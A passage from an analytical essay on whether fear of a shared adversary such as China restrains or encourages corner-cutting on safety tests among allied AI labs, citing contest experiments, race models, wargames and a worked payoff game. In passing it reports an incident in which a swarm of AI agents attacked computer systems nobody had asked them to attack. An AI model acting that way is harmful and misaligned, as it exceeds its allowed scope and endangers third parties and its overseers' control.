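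When the temptation to fight internally grows, the groups choose even more external conflict. The arrangement fails only if groups cannot make their members contribute and the gains from internal fighting are very large.

This result gives a coalition's leaders a motive to exaggerate the threat. *Effects of Social vs Asocial Threats on Group Cooperation and Manipulation of Perceived Threats* points out that leaders in particular benefit when followers overestimate a danger, because followers then cooperate more. For example, the head of a joint AI project who could not settle a quarrel over contracts might talk up China's progress. That could calm the quarrel but also speed up the race. It is unclear how often governments start conflicts for this reason. In a 2005 review of statistical studies of wars, Münster and Staal found no consensus.

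Allies can also agree to postpone their quarrel until they have dealt with the enemy. *On the Relative Sequencing of Internal and External Rent-Seeking Contests* (Dasgupta and Gupta, 2024) opens with an example of the opposite. After Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, Chiang Kai-shek concentrated on the Chinese Communists and didn't agree to a truce with them until 1937.

In their model, the two sides waste the least if both fight each other first and hold their internal contests afterwards. But if two groups of equal size each choose the order for themselves, they fight each other and hold their internal contests at the same time, which wastes the most. A group facing a single opponent can stay united if it has a leader who chooses the order for all its members. So even allies who see that their rivalry is wasteful need someone who can make them postpone it, and a coalition of sovereign states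 and private companies may have no one with that power.

### Allies who must divide the prize later

A postponed quarrel can still weaken the alliance, because members know it is coming. Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Brothers in arms*, tested this with a game in which two allies compete against a single player for a prize. Players pay for effort, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. In one version, allies who win split the prize equally, and in the other they compete for it in a second contest.

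Suppose the prize is 450 tokens and players care only about money. Allies who will share the prize should then put in 50 tokens between them, against 100 from the single player, because each ally hopes the other will pay for the victory. If the allies expect to fight each other over the prize, they should put in only 18 tokens between them, against 72 from the single player, because the second contest would use up half of what victory is worth to them.

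The Max Planck Society's *Once the conflict is over, solidarity in alliances goes out of the window* (2012) reports results that mostly fit this prediction. Allies who were going to share the prize peacefully put in half as much as the single player, and those who expected to fight each other over it put in even less. After a victory, former allies fought each other harder than strangers did over a comparable prize.

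However, in an earlier version of the paper, based on 240 participants, Ke and colleagues found that the two allies together roughly matched the single player, whether or not they would have to fight over the prize later. When they did fight, they fought about as hard as strangers. The evidence that expecting a later fight weakens an alliance is therefore less secure than the published result suggests. Winning together did not make former allies gentler with each other in either version.

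In a follow-up with 282 people, *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict*, the same three economists (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013) let victorious allies choose between sharing 450 tokens equally and fighting over them. If either ally chose to fight, both nearly always had to. Sharing gave each ally 225 tokens, while fighting should have left each with an average of 112.5 after costs.

In one version, the peaceful split was 70/30, and chance decided after the victory who got the smaller share. Even that share, 135 tokens, was worth more than the expected result of a fight, yet more alliances broke up than under an equal split. The players anticipated this and put less effort into beating the outsider.

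In two other versions, allies had to declare in advance whether they would share or fight, but the declarations weren't binding. When the declarations were public, most allies said they would share, but this did not make peaceful sharing more likely. Allies were more likely to fight when one had contributed much more than the other to the joint victory. A 100-token gap in contributions was associated with each ally putting about 34 more tokens of effort into the later fight.

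These findings are a warning for coalitions that plan to divide the gains after they win. MacAskill's plan avoids part of the problem by fixing the shares in advance. The shares are very unequal but largely follow investment, so members might resent them less than a split decided by chance. The declarations are less encouraging for labs that only announce good intentions towards one another, though promising to share money differs somewhat from promising to run a test.

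How well an alliance handles free-riding may also depend on how it forms. In *Endogenous group formation in experimental contests*, Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2013) found that people who chose to form an alliance coped better with free-riding than people who were forced into one. But people who put in more effort than average preferred to compete alone, perhaps because they expected a partner to take advantage of them. A leading AI lab could object to joining a coalition for the same reason.

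### A common target may work as well as an enemy

In all these experiments, allies faced a human opponent. The opponent may have made them cooperate, or any common goal might have done so. Jordan, Jordan and Rand (2017), in *No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation*, separated these two explanations in four online studies with 2,828 participants.

The researchers put people in groups of ten and gave each person 30 cents. Participants could keep the money or contribute some of it to a common pot, which the researchers doubled and divided equally among the ten. A person therefore got back only 2 cents for every 10 they contributed, although the group got 20.

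Some groups played only this basic game. Others could also win a prize in one of three ways: by contributing more than a rival group, which then got no prize; by beating a total that another group had set earlier, at no cost to that group; or by beating a randomly chosen number. The prize was 10 cents a person in the first three studies and just the title of "gold-star contributor" in the fourth. On average, participants contributed these shares of their money:

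| Study | No prize | Beat a rival group | Beat an earlier group's total | Beat a random number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 65% | 70% | Not tested |
| 2 | 54% | 72% | 75% | 71% |
| 3 | 59% | 74% | 69% | 72% |
| 4 | 58% | 71% | 72% | 72% |

Competition raised contributions, but a target with no competitor raised them by about the same amount. With all four studies combined, the researchers would probably have noticed a difference of 5 percentage points between competition and the other two targets. The one effect unique to competition was that participants afterwards cared less about whether members of other groups won or lost money.

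If this holds for AI labs, a coalition could get much of the benefit of a common enemy without having one. For example, its governments could set aside a payment that the labs receive only if all of their models pass the same safety tests. This shared target would reward safety directly and create less hostility towards China, which matters if the coalition hopes to reach an agreement with China one day.

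The studies differ greatly from that setting. Participants made one decision about a few cents, among strangers, and had no reason to fear the other group. A real threat might have a different effect. ProSocial World's *Does Conflict Drive Cooperation?* (2017) describes experiments that Gneezy and Fessler ran in Israel before, during and after the 2006 war with Hezbollah. During the war, people were more willing to punish those who contributed little to their group and to reward those who contributed a lot. The experiments had no comparison group that faced a shared danger such as a flood, with no enemy involved, so they cannot show whether the enemy or the danger caused the change.

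A coalition needs members who are willing to punish a lab that breaks a safety promise, but what people punish depends on what their group is trying to do. In *Intergroup Conflict and Intra-group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game*, Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2010) had groups compete in a contest where effort was costly. Towards the end, the groups' losses were 257% of what theory predicted. When members could see what each had contributed and punish one another, the losses rose to 869% of the prediction.

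In ordinary public goods experiments, punishment usually makes groups better off because it discourages members from free-riding on something useful. In a contest between groups, however, punishment discourages members from holding back, so both sides fight harder and lose more. If a lab in a coalition racing against an adversary delayed a model for three months of tests, other members might well think it was holding back.

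### Cohesion may buy speed instead of safety

These models and experiments measure how much allies fight each other and how much they contribute to a common effort. None of them lets players be careless. They support the first part of the argument, that a shared adversary can reduce rivalry between allies, but they do not test whether less rivalry makes anyone safer.

Less rivalry between allies would remove one reason for cutting corners. A lab would not need to skip a test to beat an ally to a contract if the two stopped competing for it. But skipping the test would also help the coalition get ahead of its adversary, and that reason becomes stronger as the threat grows, so the lab may skip it anyway.

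The effect on safety depends on which kind of effort it counts as in Münster's model. If safety counts as productive work, which benefits everyone whoever wins, a sharper outer contest reduces it as much as it reduces internal rivalry. In the example with two blocs, both fall by half. In Münster and Staal's model, by contrast, groups turn their internal fighting outwards and production stays the same. A greater threat leads members to do more safety work only if that work helps to win the outer contest.

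Allied labs could become so united that they agreed to skip the tests together. If every member openly accepted the lower standard and nobody broke an earlier promise, this would not count as corner-cutting, but it would be just as dangerous to everyone outside the coalition.

Safety work helps the coalition win when an accident would let the adversary win. Suppose that skipping a test raises the coalition's chance of finishing first from 50% to 60%. If the untested system has more than a one-in-six chance of failing in a way that lets the adversary win, the coalition should run the test even if its members care only about winning. The United States Navy tightened its submarine safety rules during the Cold War, so military rivalry does not always lower safety standards.

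Some AI failures could weaken the coalition against its adversary. Thieves could steal a model's weights and pass them to the adversary, or a hidden flaw could disable a military system when the coalition needed it. A serious accident could also turn the public against the project and force a long halt. Fear of the adversary gives members an extra reason to prevent these failures, but no extra reason to prevent a catastrophe that would hurt every country equally, such as an engineered pandemic.

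A lab may skip a test to win a contract even when carelessness helps the adversary. Fear of the adversary deters the lab only if it would lose more from the coalition's defeat than it would gain from the contract, or if the other members would find out in time and punish it.

A defender of the argument could accept that cohesion first makes the coalition faster, and reply that this speed can leave more room for safety. Labs that stop duplicating one another's work get further ahead of the adversary, and a leader can take more precautions than a competitor in a close race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with known capabilities, raising the coalition's lead over a fully hostile adversary from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the chance of disaster from 80% to 60%. United labs could also warn each other about dangerous faults, which competitors might prefer to keep secret.

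This is a good reply, and it gives the coalition a reason to want cohesion even if safety work does nothing to defeat the adversary. But it works only if the coalition gains more from cohesion than the adversary does. In Münster's example, both blocs unite and push equally hard, so neither gets ahead. Chinese labs compete with one another too, and fear of an American-led coalition could unite them in the same way. The coalition would also need someone who could commit all of its labs to using their lead to run tests, because if only one lab did so, an allied lab might overtake it.

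## How a shared adversary could make corner-cutting worse

The fear of a shared adversary that unites a coalition can also weaken its members' safety promises to one another. Members may accept a higher risk of an accident, or become unwilling to punish their fastest lab. The fear also justifies secrecy that can hide shortcuts from allies, and it gives members a respectable excuse for haste they wanted anyway. Any of these effects could occur without the others, and each depends on assumptions that may be false.

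### Accepting more risk to avoid losing

A member that fears the adversary will accept a greater risk of disaster if it believes that rushing makes victory much more likely and that defeat would be nearly as bad as the disaster. In 1942, physicists planning the American atomic bomb worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere and destroy all complex life. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper for the research centre GovAI, recounts that the worry lasted until the first test in 1945, and that the project went ahead partly because of fear of a German bomb. That fear helps explain why the project began, but not why it continued after Germany surrendered, two months before the test.

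Governments may also find defeat easier to imagine than an AI accident, because they have plenty of experience with rival states. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it, and so underestimate the danger of losing control of it.

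Accepting more accident risk could still be the right choice. In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger lies in the long, ambiguous period before AGI. If she is right, getting through that period faster might make war less likely, even if it made accidents more likely. But her argument is about stability between rival states, and it would justify an open decision by the whole coalition to go faster, not a member skipping a test that its allies think it has run.

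### A race between two states

Stafford and colleagues study when fear of losing leads to recklessness by modeling two states that compete to deploy a risky technology. The first to succeed gains a decisive military or political advantage. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and can see the other's level. In every period, a state can wait or deploy any version of the technology it knows how to build. Each state then has a fixed chance of moving up a level.

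Deploying a more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the two states alike. A version one step below the best a state can build is safer. A state at the top level has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster, so states have a good reason to wait. A disaster reduces each state's utility by 1, while losing the race reduces a state's utility by its enmity, which is between 0 and 1, so losing is never as bad as a disaster.

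Stafford and colleagues vary the states' knowledge, the trade-off between safety and performance, and the enmity. In one of their examples, each state has only a 1% chance of moving up a level in each period. Suppose that each attempt with the weakest version has a 14% chance of ending the race. For a state at the bottom level, 11 of those 14 percentage points are disasters, but for a state at the middle level only 1 is. Solving the model with these numbers gives the following chances that the race ends in disaster:

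| Enmity | One state at the middle level, one at the bottom | Both at the middle level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 7% |
| 0.85 | 41% | 7% |

At an enmity of 0.1, both states wait until one has mastered the technology. At 0.5, a state at the middle level deploys the weaker, safer version, while a state at the bottom waits. Above about 0.8, the trailing state gambles on a version it barely understands, because it would probably lose if it waited. If it caught up, it could take the same gamble with a much smaller chance of disaster.

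A close race can therefore be safer than one in which a hostile state is slightly behind. With less enmity, the opposite is usually true, because the laggard waits until it catches up and the risk then rises, though hardly at all with these numbers. The risk is often lowest when the laggard is too far behind for even recklessness to help. Leaders sometimes also take more risk to win before a reckless laggard causes a disaster.

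In this model, more enmity never makes the race safer, but better safety technology sometimes makes it more dangerous. In another of the paper's examples, enmity is 0.3, and deploying the most powerful version a state can build carries a 21% risk of disaster. Both states avoid that version, and the overall chance of disaster is about 4%. If researchers reduce the 21% to 16%, both states deploy their most powerful versions at once, and the overall chance rises to about 17%. Better safety technology is less likely to increase the danger when enmity is high, because hostile states would have deployed those versions anyway.

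The model supports the claim that fear of losing increases risk-taking, but it cannot show that a coalition would break its promises, because its two states make none. The states also cannot hide what they know or punish each other.

### When one "state" is several rivals

The two-state model treats each side as a single decision-maker, but that fits American AI poorly. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) imagines a leading American lab with two strong domestic competitors, each only a month behind. That lab would lose its domestic lead if it stopped for a three-month test, no matter how far behind China was.

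Stafford and colleagues think it unlikely that Britain would sacrifice safety to catch up with the United States on a new weapon. That is plausible for the British government but less so for British companies, which may be the ones running the tests.

In an adapted version of the model, a competitor should gamble when everyone else is waiting if the chance that a race-ending attempt causes disaster is smaller than its expected loss from waiting. Suppose a coalition and its adversary are equally likely to win, and the coalition's enmity towards the adversary is 0.8. A united coalition's expected loss from waiting is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so it would accept up to a 40% chance of disaster.

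If three equal labs share the coalition's half of the chances, each lab also has a one-in-three chance of losing to an ally. The table gives the highest chance of disaster that each competitor would accept:

| Who makes the decision | Without an adversary | With an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| One joint project | 0% | 40% |
| Three labs, enmity of 0.1 towards each other | 7% | 43% |
| Three labs, enmity of 0.8 towards each other | 53% | 67% |

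A shared adversary makes every competitor in the coalition more reckless, but it makes the least difference where the labs were already hostile to one another, because their rivalry alone would lead them to accept enormous risks. In a friendly coalition, nearly all of the temptation to cut corners comes from the adversary.

The comparison assumes that the coalition's total chance of winning stays at 50% when it is divided into three labs. If three labs trying different methods were more likely to beat the adversary than one project, each lab would have less to fear from waiting. Stafford and colleagues also tested a version with three competitors. Their main results held, although at intermediate levels of enmity the safest race sometimes had two leaders and one laggard. They suspect that adding more competitors would generally increase risk, because each has less hope of winning if it waits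 until the technology is safe.

### A lab too valuable to suspend

A coalition could threaten to suspend any lab that skips a promised test. But if an adversary is close behind, the lab may doubt that the other members would actually suspend it.

Suppose that skipping a test saves a lab one month, that inspectors have an 80% chance of finding out, and that the penalty is a three-month suspension. If the lab thinks there is a 60% chance that the members would enforce the penalty, it expects to lose an average of 1.4 months by skipping the test, so it runs the test. If fear of the adversary lowers that estimate to 30%, the expected loss falls to 0.7 months, which is less than the month saved, so the lab skips the test.

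The stronger the coalition's second-best lab, the less of its lead the coalition would lose by enforcing the penalty against its best one. Suppose the best lab is six months ahead of the adversary and the second-best is four months ahead. A three-month suspension would cut the best lab's lead to three months, but the second-best lab would still be four months ahead, so the coalition's lead would shrink by only two months. If the second-best lab were level with the adversary, the coalition's lead would shrink by three months. Close competition between allied labs therefore makes a suspension easier to enforce, even though it also gives the labs more reason to cut corners. A coalition with a single joint project would have no second lab to fall back on.

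The best evidence against this argument is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which Washington punished a leading American lab despite the US rivalry with China. But the government had other labs to turn to, and Anthropic had refused its terms. A lab that skipped a test to deliver a system early would give its government something it wanted, and could expect more sympathy.

The coalition could also choose penalties that don't slow anyone down. It could fine the company, or make it replace the executives responsible while the researchers kept working. Members would have much less reason to waive these penalties out of fear of the adversary. But a fine would have to be very large to matter to a lab that expected to win a decisive race.

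### Secrets kept from allies

Fear of espionage gives a lab a legitimate reason to restrict access to its work. If each of nine allied governments had an independent 2% chance per year of leaking a lab's secrets, sharing them with all nine instead of one would raise the yearly chance of a leak from 2% to 17%. A careless lab could therefore hide a skipped test by refusing full access and giving the same reason a careful lab might give.

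Allies can often check a lab's tests without learning anything that would help the adversary, and in those cases the lab cannot use the need for secrecy to cover for corner-cutting. Allies need to know whether a test took place, who ran it and what it found, while a spy would be more interested in how to build the model. Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside every frontier lab with access similar to an employee's, as supervisors sometimes do in banks. They would check that the lab was keeping its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic has committed to this without waiting for other labs.

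Evaluators would solve less of the problem for military systems. If a test shows that a model can break into an enemy's command network, the result itself is secret. A government could classify the evaluators' report, and its allies would have to trust that government's summary.

Secrecy may not hide corner-cutting from the adversary. Stafford and colleagues consider a world in which cyberattack outpaces defence and great powers can no longer keep secrets from one another. Chinese intelligence might then learn before the British government does that an American lab has skipped a test.

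### An excuse for what members wanted anyway

A lab that wants to release a model before an American competitor does can say it is hurrying to beat China. Members are likely to accept this if they already fear China and cannot easily check how close China is.

A lab that is rushing out of fear of China should slow down if it learns that China is two years behind. If it finds another reason to hurry, China was probably an excuse. Members could also ask how a particular shortcut helps against the adversary. A lab might have a good answer if it were fixing a hole in an ally's cyber defences, but probably not if it were launching a shopping assistant.

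The reports about OpenAI's shorter safety tests in 2025 suggest that an adversary may have little to do with the decision to cut corners, since the competitors the company reportedly wanted to keep up with were all American. In public, though, companies often talk about foreign rivals. Rendall and colleagues quote Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". He may well believe these actions are important, but they would also benefit Meta.

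A lab that would lose customers and staff if it admitted to skipping a test for money may lose far fewer if it can present the decision as patriotic. This excuse makes no difference to a lab that would have skipped the test anyway, but some borderline labs will cut corners only because they have it. Karpf, who thinks the direction of any new technology "bends toward money", would presumably expect many such cases.

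### What players did in simulated races

Role-playing exercises give some idea of how people respond when they face foreign and domestic rivals at once. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising over four years. Players represent governments and AI companies and decide what to develop, whom to work with and how to respond to crises.

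Players representing the American government tended to focus on China, while those representing labs focused on speed. American leaders and companies often disagreed about autonomous weapons, but they made deals over policy or resources. Players of all kinds tried to acquire researchers and computing power. Attacks on the chip supply slowed AI progress but didn't stop it, and they made the simulated world less stable.

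These observations fit the idea that a government watching a foreign rival may neglect safety at home, but they are weak evidence for it. They are facilitators' impressions of the games, and no comparison group played without China. The games also predate the AI agents of 2026, and a moderator decides what happens after each move. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a Paris session with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made an invasion of Taiwan more likely. The export ban is some evidence of how such people think, but the higher risk of invasion was the moderator's own judgement.

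RAND has since run exercises in which players advise the American president during an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario. Players first learn that China has started a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has reached AGI and asks for government support.

Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity tended to recommend speeding up American AI or hindering China's. Those who cared more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures.

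People given the same news about the same adversary reacted in opposite ways, depending on what they already feared most. That counts against any simple rule that a threat makes governments reckless. But other differences between the players may explain their reactions, and the exercise tested advice about national policy, not whether a lab would keep a promise to its allies.

RAND's programme has grown well beyond that scenario. Girven reports 52 two-hour sessions across nine crisis scenarios in about a year. They add up to more than 1,400 hours of play, which implies an average of at least 13 players per session. With that many sessions, RAND could learn more by varying the threat, for instance by telling half the groups that China was two years behind.

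### Would slowing down help China?

The same disagreement broke out in public in September 2026, when Amodei called on the industry to slow down. He argued for this because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if labs used the time to make their models safer. He also wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice labs' commercial advantage or the American lead.

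The claim that a coordinated slowdown would preserve each lab's commercial position is easier to defend than the claim that it would preserve the American lead. If every lab in the coalition slows down equally, none loses its place to another. But the American lead also depends on what China does. Suppose the coalition is nine months ahead and works at half speed for a year while China continues at full speed. The coalition makes six months of progress and China makes twelve, so the lead shrinks to three months.

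Amodei estimates that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese labs, so a delay of a year or two would use up the whole lead unless China slowed down too. China might slow down because it agreed to, because it could not get enough chips, or because its labs relied heavily on learning from American models. Amodei's plan includes coordination with authoritarian governments, but he accepts that this may be much harder than coordination among democracies.

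Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had said the main task for the United States and its allies was to avoid "squandering our advantage", which it attributed largely to computing power. The two positions are compatible if tighter chip controls hold China back while the coalition slows down. Without such controls, Amodei is asking the coalition to give up some of the lead that his company wanted it to protect.

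Some critics thought a slowdown would sacrifice too much speed. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with President Trump, who had declared that whoever wins AI wins. If victory in AI decides everything, even a small loss of speed is hard to justify. But the slogan leaves open how long a lead has to be and whether the winner could control what it had built.

China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. This is some evidence that Beijing did not expect to benefit, though governments often denounce proposals in public that they would be happy to exploit. The reaction is also a bad sign for coordination between the US and China.

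Other critics doubt that "race" is the right description. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. He asks what the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If a small lead is worth much less than the coalition believes, the coalition also loses much less by taking three months for a safety test.

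Rendall and colleagues go further, arguing that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence and that an American rush could provoke such a race. They want the United States to work on safety both alone and with other countries. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a game-theory study for RAND, gives this some support. In its model, including the risk of shared catastrophes can create conditions for cooperation.

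China's intentions are hard to establish from outside, and "does not yet appear" is consistent with a secret programme or a later change of policy. But coalition members' beliefs about China affect corner-cutting more than what China is actually doing. A lab that wrongly thinks a Chinese competitor is a month behind has as much reason to skip a test as one that is right. Reliable information about Chinese progress could therefore make frightened labs more careful if it showed that they had more time than they thought, but less careful if it showed that China was close. It would do little to restrain a lab that was using China as an excuse.

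## What decides the direction: a worked example

A shared adversary can restrain corner-cutting or encourage it, depending on a few assumptions that a small game can separate. The game's numbers are made up only to make each step easy to check, and they don't describe any real lab.

### Two labs, careful or fast

Two allied labs have promised each other and their governments to run a full set of safety tests. Each can be careful and run them all, or be fast and skip some. Each fast lab adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, in which each lab would lose 200. If there is no disaster and the coalition beats the adversary, the labs divide a prize of 100. If the adversary wins instead, each lab loses 100. Labs that work at the same speed split the prize equally. If only one is fast, it gets 70%.

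With k fast labs, and a chance p that the coalition wins if there is no disaster, a lab's average payoff is:

(1 − 0.05k) × [p × share × 100 − (1 − p) × 100] − 10k

The square brackets hold what the lab expects if there is no disaster, and 10k is the expected loss from a disaster (0.05k × 200).

Suppose first that there is no adversary, so the coalition always wins. A lone fast lab has a 95% chance of collecting 70, which is worth 66.5, and loses 10 on average to disasters, which leaves 56.5. In each cell below, Lab A's payoff comes first:

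| No adversary | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 50, 50 | 18.5, 56.5 |
| **A fast** | 56.5, 18.5 | 25, 25 |

A and B each gain 6.5 by being fast, whatever the other does. Both therefore end up with 25 when they could have had 50, which is the prisoner's dilemma again. Both would welcome a rule that bound them equally. Bueno de Mesquita makes this point about real companies in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, saying that firms may support regulation because common limits relieve the pressure to keep pace with rivals.

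### A close adversary that shortcuts help to beat

Now add an adversary. The coalition has a 50% chance of winning if both labs are careful, 70% if one is fast and 80% if both are:

| Shortcuts help | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | −25, −25 | −18.55, 8.05 |
| **A fast** | 8.05, −18.55 | −2, −2 |

Being the first to go fast is now worth about 33 instead of 6.5. The labs are also no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, because each would rather both go fast (−2) than both be careful (−25). *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this kind of game a "deadlock".

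If the two labs could rewrite their promises, they would openly agree to drop the tests, which would be a lower standard but not corner-cutting. But if their governments hold them to the old promise, each lab would gain about five times as much from quietly breaking it as it would have without the adversary. Labs that would have welcomed a common rule would now lobby against it.

This happens because the shortcut raises the coalition's chance of winning from 50% to 70%, which accounts for about 32 of the gain from going fast. The adversary's existence alone would have the opposite effect. If the coalition's chance were 50% whatever the labs did, the gain would fall from 6.5 to 0.75, because a bigger share is worth less when the coalition may not win the prize. Münster also found that an outside contest can reduce rivalry between allies, though in his model it does so by drawing away their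 effort.

Real contests differ in how much a shortcut would change the outcome. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of winning.

### Equal shares of the prize

Suppose the labs agree to split the prize equally whichever of them is faster. Their payoffs are then always the same as each other's:

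| Payoff to each lab | Both careful | One fast | Both fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 50 | 37.5 | 25 |
| Adversary that shortcuts help to beat | −25 | −5.25 | −2 |

Equal shares remove each lab's reason to beat its ally. Without an adversary, speed then brings only risk, so both labs are careful. But if there is an adversary, each lab still has a reason to beat it, and does best by being fast whatever the other lab does.

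The next table shows what a lab gains by being the first to go fast, if the coalition starts with a 50% chance of winning:

| Coalition's chance after the first shortcut | Faster lab takes 70% | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −15.4 | −23 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −8.75 |
| 60% | 16.9 | 5.5 |
| 70% | 33.05 | 19.75 |

If the faster lab gets a 70% share, it gains from a shortcut as long as the coalition still has at least a 49.5% chance against the adversary, so it may skip a test even when doing so does not improve that chance. With equal shares, it gains only if the shortcut raises the chance above 56%. Between those two figures, the first shortcut leaves the two labs worse off in total, and equal shares would prevent it. Above 56%, the two labs also gain in total, so a sharing rule cannot stop it.

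A larger model also suggests that how labs divide the prize matters a great deal. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three labs choose how much of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. When arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, they devote 50%, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. When chance alone decides who wins, they devote 0.33%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 12%. A single rule chosen to maximise the labs' joint payoff would lower it to 6%.

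Gan set up the model so that racing labs would spend 50%, and took the 75% chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. With a 25% chance instead, removing the contest for the prize closes 69% of the gap between racing and the common rule, down from 91%. The contest also seems less important if each lab first has to count all the harm its research risks doing to the others, because removing the contest then closes only 20% to 39% of the original gap. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than its size.

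### When shortcuts set the coalition back

Skipping tests might instead help the adversary, for instance because thieves steal a badly protected model. Suppose the coalition has a 70% chance of winning if both labs are careful, 60% if one is fast and 50% if both are. The faster lab again takes 70% of the prize:

| Shortcuts hurt | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 5, 5 | −30.9, −8.1 |
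| **A fast** | −8.1, −30.9 | −42.5, −42.5 |

Each lab now does best by being careful, whatever the other does. Without the adversary, both labs would have been fast with the same 70% share. In this case the adversary has the effect the optimists hope for, and the labs keep their promises without inspectors or penalties.

This result is fragile. Suppose the 60% were 69%, so that a single shortcut lowered the coalition's chance of winning by 1 percentage point instead of 10. A lab that cut corners alone would then get 6.4, which beats the 5 it would get by being careful, while its careful ally would drop to −19.8. At 68%, cutting corners alone would get the lab only 4.8, so it would stay careful. Nobody could measure a difference of one percentage point in the chance of winning an AI race. The adversary restrains the labs only if shortcuts clearly harm the coalition, because a lab will accept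 a little harm in exchange for a larger share.

The prisoner's dilemma without an adversary is just as sensitive. It holds if the faster lab's share of the prize is 64%, but not if it is 63%. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cautions readers to look at the order of the payoffs in its tables, not the specific numbers. That advice is sensible here too, but near these thresholds even the order is uncertain.

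### How bad defeat is, compared with disaster

Fear of the adversary can push the labs in either direction. The next table varies what defeat costs each lab and shows the gain from being the first to go fast, with a 70% share for the faster lab:

| Cost of defeat | Shortcuts help the coalition | Shortcuts hurt the coalition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.55 | −5.1 |
| 100 | 33.05 | −13.1 |
| 200 | 54.55 | −21.1 |

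Greater fear strengthens whatever incentive labs already have. It makes them more reckless if they believe shortcuts help them win, and more careful if they believe shortcuts hurt their chances. In the race that Stafford and colleagues modelled, more enmity never makes anyone safer, but in that model the riskier version of the technology is also more likely to win.

When shortcuts help, the harm from defeat also determines whether the labs would agree to hurry. If it is below about 28, they would prefer that both be careful, though each is tempted to be fast. Above that, they would rather both be fast.

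A costlier disaster has the opposite effect. With the cost of defeat back at 100 and shortcuts that help, these are the outcomes:

| Cost of a disaster to each lab | What the labs do |
|---|---|
| Below 430 | Both are fast, and both prefer this to both being careful |
| 430 to 531 | Both are fast, although both would do better if both were careful |
| 531 to 861 | One is fast and the other careful |
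| Above 861 | Both are careful |

Without the adversary, a disaster cost above 330 would keep both labs careful. The adversary raises that figure to 861, so labs that take disaster quite seriously may still skip tests.

This comparison also matters in models of races between two countries. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds that countries are more likely to speed up when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks. When the risks seem larger, countries may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the harm to a state from losing control of superintelligence can exceed what it could gain by winning. When that harm is large enough, both states do best by pausing, even if they are purely self-interested.

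In the LessWrong post's model, how bad it is to lose has no effect on whether two rivals can agree to pause, because if both pause, nobody builds the AI and nobody loses. But allied labs can trust each other completely, both hold back and still lose to the adversary, so they still have reason to fear defeat after settling their own rivalry.

### What the game leaves out

The labs choose only once. If they played repeatedly, they could keep their promises in the prisoner's dilemma by threatening to be fast forever after either lab breaks one. Ignoring the chance that a disaster ends the game, this works if the chance of another round is at least 21%. It cannot work when both labs prefer to be fast, because the threatened outcome is then one they want. Fudenberg and Koh prove a similar result for two firms. When the risk of disaster is low enough to make the threat of racing credible, the firms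 can keep to a safe pace permanently only if each earns at least as much as it would if both raced.

The example also has no monitoring. If there is no adversary, an inspector who catches half of all shortcuts could deter the first one with a penalty of just over 13. When shortcuts help to beat an adversary, the penalty has to be more than 66.

The labs in this example also know all the numbers, whereas real labs have to guess. Suppose a lab has a careful ally but does not know whether shortcuts help or hurt, as in the two games with an adversary above. It should go fast if it thinks there is more than a 28% chance that they help. A lab could therefore take a shortcut even if it believed that doing so would probably damage the coalition.

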